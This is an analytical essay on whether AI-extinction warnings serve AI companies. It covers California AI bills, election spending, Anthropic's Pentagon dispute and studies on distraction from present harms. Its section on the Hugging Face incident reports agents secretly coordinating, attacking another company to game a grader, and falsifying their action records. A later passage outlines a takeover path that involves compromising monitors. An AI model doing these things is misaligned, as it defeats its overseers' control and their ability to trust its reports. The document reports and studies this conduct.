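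Anthropic asked State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to remove the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, and he largely agreed. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A critic can fairly say that the company most worried about catastrophe helped weaken the means of preventing one. Anthropic argued at the time that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should punish bad results instead of prescribing methods. That position still leaves companies liable for harm, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Gebru's charge.

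Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53. Supporting the law required little change from the company, which already published a safety framework and said that the law would formalise what leading laboratories were doing. The law could also help Anthropic a little by stopping rivals from abandoning the practice, but that would be an advantage over OpenAI and Google, whereas Sacks had accused Anthropic of harming start-ups. In his public reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had supported this exemption because start-ups are among its most important customers. He is right about the text of the law. A safety law can still harm start-ups if it makes large developers slower to release the models they build on, but that harm is very different from the one Stigler described.

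The strongest push to limit liability has come from people who think the danger is exaggerated. Companies and investors who wanted lighter rules asked the federal government to override the states. After Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump tried to block state regulation by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Anthropic had opposed the ban in Congress. Supporters of federal control spoke about innovation and the race with China, and seldom about extinction.

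The voluntary standards that several chief executives signed at the White House in September 2026 fit Gebru's account better. Some of the industry's leaders had called for a slowdown weeks earlier because of a danger to humanity, and the standards were not binding. But the executives signed alongside a president who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, so their fear of AI may have had little to do with the signing.

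### What the election money was for

AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to non-profits that do not have to name their donors. The donors funded campaigns with opposite aims, although critics sometimes treat the donations as one industry's money.

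Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz support the network Leading the Future, which has received $80.8 million according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million between them, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, including those on consumer protection and liability. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) likewise describes the spending as an attempt to fend off state laws. Meta set up separate committees, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* found that the two largest, with $65 million between them, were still dormant in June.

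Anthropic has funded the other side. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, bringing its total to $40 million. The company said the group could not use the money to influence any candidate's election. This restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs connected to the group.

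The two networks opposed each other over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him in his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries. Citation Needed attributes $8.2 million of spending against Bores to Leading the Future. Bores lost in June even though, if the two counts are compatible, the network that wanted stricter rules spent more on him than the network that wanted to defeat him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for the industry's money.

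In November, by contrast, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions*. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress with help from the Public First network. The Democrats that network backed did well, but most of its Republicans lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to isolate because Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year.

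The totals are uncertain too. Gage counts $27.9 million of spending by committees that want light regulation, and $44.4 million by committees that want safety rules or oppose the industry's political power. But Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone is $37.6 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found the network had moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

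Even rough figures count against the charge that the leading companies as a group use fear to obtain rules that keep out competitors, because the president of OpenAI is paying to prevent such rules. The charge could still be true of Anthropic, which has paid for stricter regulation and could easily afford to comply with it. But a company that sincerely feared AI would spend its money the same way, so the donations don't show whether Anthropic's fear is sincere. The content of the laws is better evidence, and so far the laws Anthropic has endorsed have mainly burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals.

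The elections are also evidence against the idea that fear is good advertising, at least to voters. An NBC exit poll that Gage cites found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated the public's dislike of data centres and of systems that would "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Talk of AI's dangers may still have appealed to investors, but it hurts the companies if it also turns voters against their data centres.

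### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Keeping two of its safety limits hurt Anthropic in 2026. American defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

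The rest of this account comes from Judge Rita Lin's findings in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or compromise military systems. He also suggested that he might instead compel Anthropic to provide Claude under a law for goods essential to national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

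Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under different procurement laws, and got opposite rulings. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She noted that officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company despite supposedly regarding it as a saboteur. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude presented a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

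ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

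This case is hard to reconcile with the view that safety talk is only marketing. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and it knew that refusal would be costly because Hegseth had spelled out the penalty in advance. Part of its argument was also unflattering to its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, while Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities". On surveillance, however, Amodei did emphasise the technology's power, writing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible".

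The dispute also fits badly with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was attempting regulatory capture. A company can attempt capture and fail, but Anthropic was quarrelling with the government whose favour it would have needed.

A determined critic can still point out that, before the quarrel, Anthropic had already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so it had relaxed its limits for a large customer. Its public stand against the Trump administration may also have won it admirers among customers and potential recruits. And the dispute wasn't about extinction, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't show whether its leaders believe their warnings about that. But the refusal does count against O'Sullivan's claim that warnings of superintelligence draw attention away from present abuses. Two of his main examples are surveillance and automated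 weapons, and Anthropic, which he accuses of "safety theatre", gave up military business over them.

### The argument for building it anyway

The critics' best-supported charge is that AI companies present themselves as indispensable, partly because the companies make this argument openly. Anthropic says it exists because powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and developers who care about safety should be at the frontier when it arrives. O'Sullivan describes this reasoning, which permits a company to build what it fears as long as someone else might build it first.

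People who share Anthropic's fear object to this as strongly as O'Sullivan does. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI may well kill everyone. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but says their example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but said it would be better if no company were progressing towards superintelligence.

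But the appeal to inevitability does not depend on fear of extinction. In October 2025, Sacks told an audience that the United States was in a race with China, which he described as the only other country able to win, and he used that race to argue for speed. Even if everyone stopped talking about extinction, the companies could still say that somebody would build the technology and that it should be them.

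Taken literally, the executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 are evidence against the charge, since a company that wants to seem indispensable should not ask to be slowed. But a company loses nothing by asking unless someone imposes a slowdown, and the companies kept building in the meantime.

### Motive and truth

Albergotti, citing his long experience of weighing corporate claims, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Altman's early writing also suggests sincerity. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he helped found OpenAI and long before it had anything to sell. But people can grow attached to a belief that later makes them rich, and the early date does not explain why Altman went on to build what he had warned about.

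Whether a warning about AI is true is a separate question from whether it serves AI companies, as it was with Ross's claim about mosquitoes. If a chief executive would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, we should give his word less weight, but not the test results or the arguments of people outside the companies. The same applies to Sacks and Andreessen when they say the danger is exaggerated.

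A company's warning deserves more weight when it hurts the company's own interests, and the state laws do not yet impose much on companies. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require them to publish plans and report accidents. Neither lets a state stop a release, so a company can support both without accepting any limit on the power of the systems it builds.

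## How AI safety researchers have replied

In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked both the argument for fearing superintelligence and the kind of people who believed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, sorted his criticisms into eleven of the argument and eleven of the believers. MIRI wrote in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that surface appearances are "genuinely useful, but only to a point". Safety researchers still mostly reply by defending the argument, and when critics turn to the believers, they answer that the believers are more varied than the critics suppose.

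### The case without longtermism

The shortest reply to the charge that AI safety rests on an exotic philosophy is to calculate the expected deaths among people alive today. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, which is more than die from all causes in a year. The calculation includes no future or digital people. Roughly one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, so about 8 million of those expected deaths would be among the very poorest.

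This shows how much is at stake, but not how much anyone can do about it. A research programme that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million lives in expectation, while one that left the risk unchanged would save none, however great the danger. Anyone seeking money for safety research therefore also needs evidence that the research works, and Ahmed's complaint that there is no agreed measure of progress applies here.

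Most critics dispute the 1 percent figure itself. Müller and Spielkamp object that such figures come from asking experts about something that has never happened. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio proposed dealing with uncertain probabilities by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would cause, then averaging the result over the range of probabilities that experts give. If we think the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the average is 1 percent and the expected number of deaths is again 80 million. On this reasoning, being unsure of the probability does not justify treating it as zero, because the expected loss is small only if we are almost certain that the danger is unreal.

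A critic can answer that averaging guesses only produces another guess, and that the same method would lend weight to any catastrophe a panel was asked about. Bengio partly agrees, and wrote that a good poll would need people with expertise well beyond AI. In a longer 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm. Knowing how to build AI systems does not make these researchers experts on how armies or governments would respond to a dangerous one. Bengio compares their answers to economists' long-range forecasts, which he would not ignore but would not use as the only basis for policy. He also thinks 5 percent is far too high for the comparison with Pascal's wager to hold.

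The essay relies more on an argument about instructions. Suppose engineers give an AI system a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the system can't easily reach the goal while obeying the rule, it will look for readings of the rule that let it reach the goal anyway, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts we would get many chances to do the same with a system much cleverer than the lawyers.

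This argument depends on a system pursuing its goal persistently enough to look for loopholes, not on a forecast or a view about future generations. In 2024, a critic could reasonably say that no chatbot pursued goals this way.

Bengio and Gebru also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio thinks the stakes are so high that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs "very strong evidence". Gebru told Duran that when reporters ask how she knows there are no machine gods, she answers that she is not the person they should be asking. Gebru is applying the familiar rule that a sceptic doesn't have to disprove every marvel somebody predicts, and Bengio the equally familiar rule that a drug company must show a drug is safe before selling it. The rule for drugs can apply to AI products whether or not superintelligence is possible, and O'Sullivan, who thinks the talk of superintelligence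 serves the companies, wants developers to meet it.

### Researchers from outside the movement

Safety researchers also point out that some of the most prominent people who fear AI are independent of effective altruism. Lovely (2024) notes in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of the extinction statement of May 2023. That October they were listed first on a paper warning of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. The psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman was a co-author.

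Bengio described his change of mind in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He had read several books on AI safety and knew some of the arguments, but did not take them seriously. After seeing ChatGPT, he realized the technology was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected, and he began to wonder whether his children and grandchild would have a life in ten or twenty years. His surprise at ChatGPT is a reason to think the danger is nearer, and his love for his family explains why he acted on it, but neither has anything to do with settling other galaxies.

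One test in this dispute is whether someone would have come to believe in the danger even if it were not real. Hinton's testimony passes part of that test, because campus reading groups and grants from Open Philanthropy cannot explain why a famous professor late in his career would decide that his life's work might be a threat. But he was not wholly independent of the community, since he had learned the arguments from books. MIRI had already listed him in 2017 among ten established researchers who made the concern look respectable. The list also included Shane Legg, who had been on the Extropian mailing list with Yudkowsky, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

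Appeals to eminent researchers are also weakened by the fact that some eminent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, rejects their fears. Bengio calls him a friend and has debated him many times. People with experience in the industry also hold different views. Isabelle Kohout, who spent years building and researching AI, treated the beliefs that pervade the technology world as an ideology that explains many of the industry's contradictions in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026).

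### Opposing the companies because of the danger

Since his Jacobin cover story, the journalist Garrison Lovely has argued to the left that if AI might kill everyone, the obvious people to oppose are the ones building it. For the story, he consulted about three dozen people, including Bengio, Yudkowsky, and the AI ethics researchers Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. He began with powerful men who did not fear extinction enough, such as Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist", meaning unfairly biased towards humans. On this account, the elite are typically indifferent to the danger, while everyone else fears it.

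Lovely argued that companies want a machine that can do any job without wages, rest or a union, and that a machine that capable might also escape control. It would be worth so much that its owners would find it about as hard to unplug as the New York Stock Exchange. He concluded that the division that matters is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it "more human", and that safety and ethics researchers belong on the same side.

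In Jacobin, he later blamed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on industry pressure, and in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* he argued that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. His book *Obsolete* appeared in 2026. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, he asked effective altruists for help with publicity and said he wanted to inform "skeptics and lefties" in particular. The publisher's page, OR Books' *Obsolete*, carries praise from Luke Kemp, who shares the field's fear even though he and Cremer had called its methods unfit for purpose.

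Bengio makes a similar appeal for an alliance. People have asked him to stop discussing catastrophe because they think it takes attention from human rights violations. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of exploited children. He argues that people who warn of catastrophe and people who defend human rights both want governments to protect the public from companies, and that the industry's lobbyists benefit when the two groups fight. Experiments could test whether his warnings do take attention from other harms.

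A socialist critic could argue that Lovely's case doesn't need the threat of extinction, because a perfectly obedient machine that did everyone's job would still impoverish workers and enrich its owners, which is reason enough to oppose the companies. Lovely could answer that an uncontrollable machine would be dangerous even if the workers owned it, so the left should want to stop it, not just share its profits. But that answer makes capitalism less central to the problem. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and still raced to build nuclear and biological weapons, and Lovely has acknowledged that the philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point to him. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, observes that he looks at obsolescence from above, as a problem of political economy, while other recent books start with workers. Critics of AI safety have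 often complained about this view from above.

Two resignations from Google DeepMind show how much the concerns of AI safety researchers and their critics can overlap. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and that about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed it. In October, the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasted her reasons with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". Turner comes from the field that critics associate with those fears, but he left for much the same reason as Liguori.

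Turner's account also gives the critics some support. His essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* opens with killings by Department of Homeland Security officers in January 2026 and describes his attempts to mobilise leading AI researchers at a conference. One heading reads "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". He evidently thought that people who speak readily about future catastrophe had been too quiet about what governments were already doing with AI.

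### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, critics could no longer say that machines which scheme against their makers existed only in stories and contrived experiments. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises in July 2026, and it invited outside investigators to find out what had gone wrong. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company.

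METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, so they looked for a way to deceive the program that marked their work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's first account, that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the marking worked.

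Some agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and took part anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

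This looks very much like Bengio's loophole argument in practice. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. They did so in pursuit of a narrow goal that they could not reach honestly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months, by February 2027, agents would probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company.

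One reader of her post questioned whether "rogue" was the right word, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their task, using secrecy and teamwork because they helped. This makes the agents seem less sinister, but safety researchers have long said that a machine could be dangerous without malice. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no connection to the internet or to one another. Ringer had made a similar point about the company's responsibility, and it is a good one.

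Both critics and safety researchers can cite one of METR's findings. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate correct answers, but held back because they believed the marking program would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get round this check, which METR understood OpenAI had never implemented. Gebru complained to Democracy Now! in October that executives were not discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and the agents are a strong example. A safety researcher would reply that a faulty system able to organise hundreds of agents is more alarming than a reliable one.

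METR acknowledges most of its report's limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read much of the material. The investigators also said they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Still, the main evidence is records rather than judgements about the future. Critics of AI safety could check the findings themselves if OpenAI let them read the same records.

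### Which sceptical claims have lasted

In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questioned whether beating tests of language understanding brought researchers closer to machines that understood language in general, or whether the field had been "led down the garden path". The parrot comparison, which Gebru repeated to The Markup the following year, still fits how developers begin training a model, but it has proved a poor guide to what the finished systems can do. We would not ordinarily call it parroting when systems plan together for days, experiment on unfamiliar software and find answers that nobody had supplied.

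The sceptics were not alone in underestimating the technology. Bengio says that before ChatGPT he and most other AI researchers thought such abilities were decades away. He thinks asking whether a machine has "true" intelligence distracts from what it can achieve. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the break-in whether or not the agents understood anything.

Other objections from the same years have held up better. AI still depends on people to keep it running, as Richards and colleagues stressed in 2023, and the agents of July 2026 ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Bengio replies that AI able to do research could speed up robotics until machines no longer depended on people, which may be right but is still a forecast. Gebru also told The Markup that calling models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". That objection still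 applies as models improve, and a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has more reason to blame the agents. "Stochastic Parrots" also warned about bias and environmental harm, and those warnings did not depend on language models staying weak.

### What the field has conceded

AI safety has drifted away from effective altruism, the movement that funded much of its early work. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) reported that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, that its student groups were often displacing effective altruist ones, and that some people in the field saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade away. He wanted effective altruism to find a new purpose in helping society through the arrival of AGI, and to do much more work on subjects outside ordinary AI safety.

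MacAskill's list includes several subjects that critics had accused the field of neglecting, such as the concentration of power in human hands, AI-assisted coups, and the preservation of democracy. He suggested that about 15 percent of people in the movement should work mainly on neglected subjects like these, rising to 30 percent or more. He said that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some employers, including shares, while hardly anyone was training people for many of the other subjects. Bengio had already written in 2024 that controlling AI would not be enough, because a company or government might use an obedient superintelligence to oppress everyone else.

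The critics have reason to doubt how deep the change goes. MacAskill's list also includes the governance of space and the political rights of AI systems, so the older vision of the future has survived. People who drop the name can also remain in the same network. MacAskill quotes a colleague's list of influential people who are at least close to effective altruism, which includes Yudkowsky, Hubinger, and two of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. METR calls for inquiries into such incidents to be independent of the companies, but an inquiry could meet that standard and still be staffed entirely by people who had long expected machines to misbehave.

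Money may now tie the movement more closely to the industry. MacAskill expected the rising value of AI companies to leave hundreds of people with very large sums to donate, totalling billions of dollars. A movement funded by AI shares has a financial stake in the companies whose power it proposes to study. MacAskill did not discuss that conflict when he set out his plans for the money, though he did criticise the movement for asking, since the collapse of FTX, what was good for its brand instead of what was true.

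### The disagreement over probability

People who accept all the evidence so far can still disagree greatly about the danger. Cotra's route from the July incident to a takeover has roughly five steps. First, agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Second, they would compromise the systems meant to detect it. Third, people would keep supplying computing power and better models, and the agents would recruit those models. Fourth, the company would hand over so much of its work that the agents would control it. Fifth, governments and armies would come to depend on the AI systems, which would allow the agents to seize power.

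Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reader gives each of the five steps a 90 percent chance once the previous steps have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent. A second reader who gives each step 50 percent gets about 3 percent, and a third who gives each 10 percent gets one in 100,000. The first reader will think this is more urgent than nearly everything else, and the third may find that view baffling. The third can add that people tend to overestimate the chance of a detailed story because they forget to multiply. The first can answer that this is only one route, and the chances of other routes have to be added.

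Bristow and colleagues suspected that this factual disagreement was behind most of the others, and neither side can settle it by examining the other's motives. Some of the steps can be checked against evidence, including how often agents evade monitoring, how quickly companies notice, and how much of their own research they hand over to AI. The companies hold most of that evidence, and METR could examine only the part that OpenAI agreed to show it.

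## Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so testing it fully would require comparing our world with one in which nobody had warned about extinction. Since that is impossible, researchers look for signs of displacement in public concern, news coverage, donations and government agendas. Displacement in one of these doesn't imply displacement in the others, because a newspaper reader can worry about both biased software and rogue machines, while a committee with limited time may have to choose between them.

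### What the argument needs

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from press articles and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies steer public discussion towards future dangers;
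- politicians aim their proposals at future AI.

A further premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the team asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

They found the causal step to be the weakest part of the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about extinction. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk.

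The reply is less convincing about companies. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, but a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk about future risks. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might prioritise cleaning up training data, which would do little to reduce existential risk on some accounts of it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the institute's critics may want evidence from elsewhere.

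### What people worry about after reading of catastrophe

The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

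Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three groups would read the same style of writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

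The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
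| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

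The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they had absorbed what they read. Most of their ratings of present harms rose slightly or stayed the same, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right about individuals. In all four groups of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing present harms.

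The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, in ratings of how much present harms would matter. It narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the third experiment's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is consistent with a fall of at most 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But the third experiment had no British participants, and everyone rated every statement, whereas people in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A small distraction effect in Britain therefore remains possible.

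The paper's title is blunter than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of participants reading five headlines, so they don't show the effect of reading such headlines for three years. Participants can also raise all their ratings at once, whereas using more of a budget or parliamentary timetable for one issue leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open how agencies set agendas, award money and choose experts. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can open a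 "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Some campaigners doubt that talk of extinction moves the public much. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to win support for regulation, concludes that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. CFG was looking for messages that work, so it had no reason to underrate extinction messages if they were effective. The November 2026 elections fit this conclusion, since voters turned against the industry over data centres, a present-day grievance, two months after Coxon's resignation put extinction on the front pages.

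### How much of the news extinction takes up

Extinction gets less coverage than critics of AI safety sometimes imply. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about the negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of them, discrimination and bias in 13 percent, privacy in 13.6 percent and economic risks in about a quarter. Environmental risks appeared least often, in 1.9 percent.

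GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and its overall accuracy was modest, although existential risk was one of the categories it recognised fairly well. The more serious problem is that shares of coverage can't show whether one topic displaced another. Environmental harm might have received more space if extinction had received less, or editors might have given it little space anyway because they found it dull.

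A smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), followed the debate over time. Three researchers read every opinion piece about AI they could find in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of the 74 pieces, 31 argued about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential ones, and the rest about neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but the short-term kind grew faster. If extinction had been crowding out present harms in these newspapers, we would expect the long-term kind to have grown faster.

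No politician wrote any of the 11 long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them. The sample is small, and one of the researchers had co-written a piece whose headline said that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, although only her colleagues classified that piece.

Counts of articles about "discrimination" can also mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that discrimination and toxic content made up 36 percent of coverage in right-leaning American outlets and 25 percent in left-leaning ones. But much of this coverage on the right complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, and AI ethics researchers probably would not count that as attention to the people they are worried about.

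Enthusiasm about AI may crowd out attention to present harms more than fear of extinction does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that journalists judged AI favourably and wrote about it in economic terms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks reported AI incidents, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they seem to get more attention. That would happen if product launches and share prices were taking up more of the coverage, regardless of what anyone wrote about extinction.

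### Grunewald's five indicators

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a December 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. Grunewald works in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety camp, but he complained that both sides were making claims they had not checked. He looked at five indicators and called each one weak on its own.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main American measure on AI after extinction became news, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". The order shows that one text can cover both kinds of danger, though we can't know what it would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, later said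 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and cited the order as a case in which the safety and ethics camps had unintentionally helped each other.

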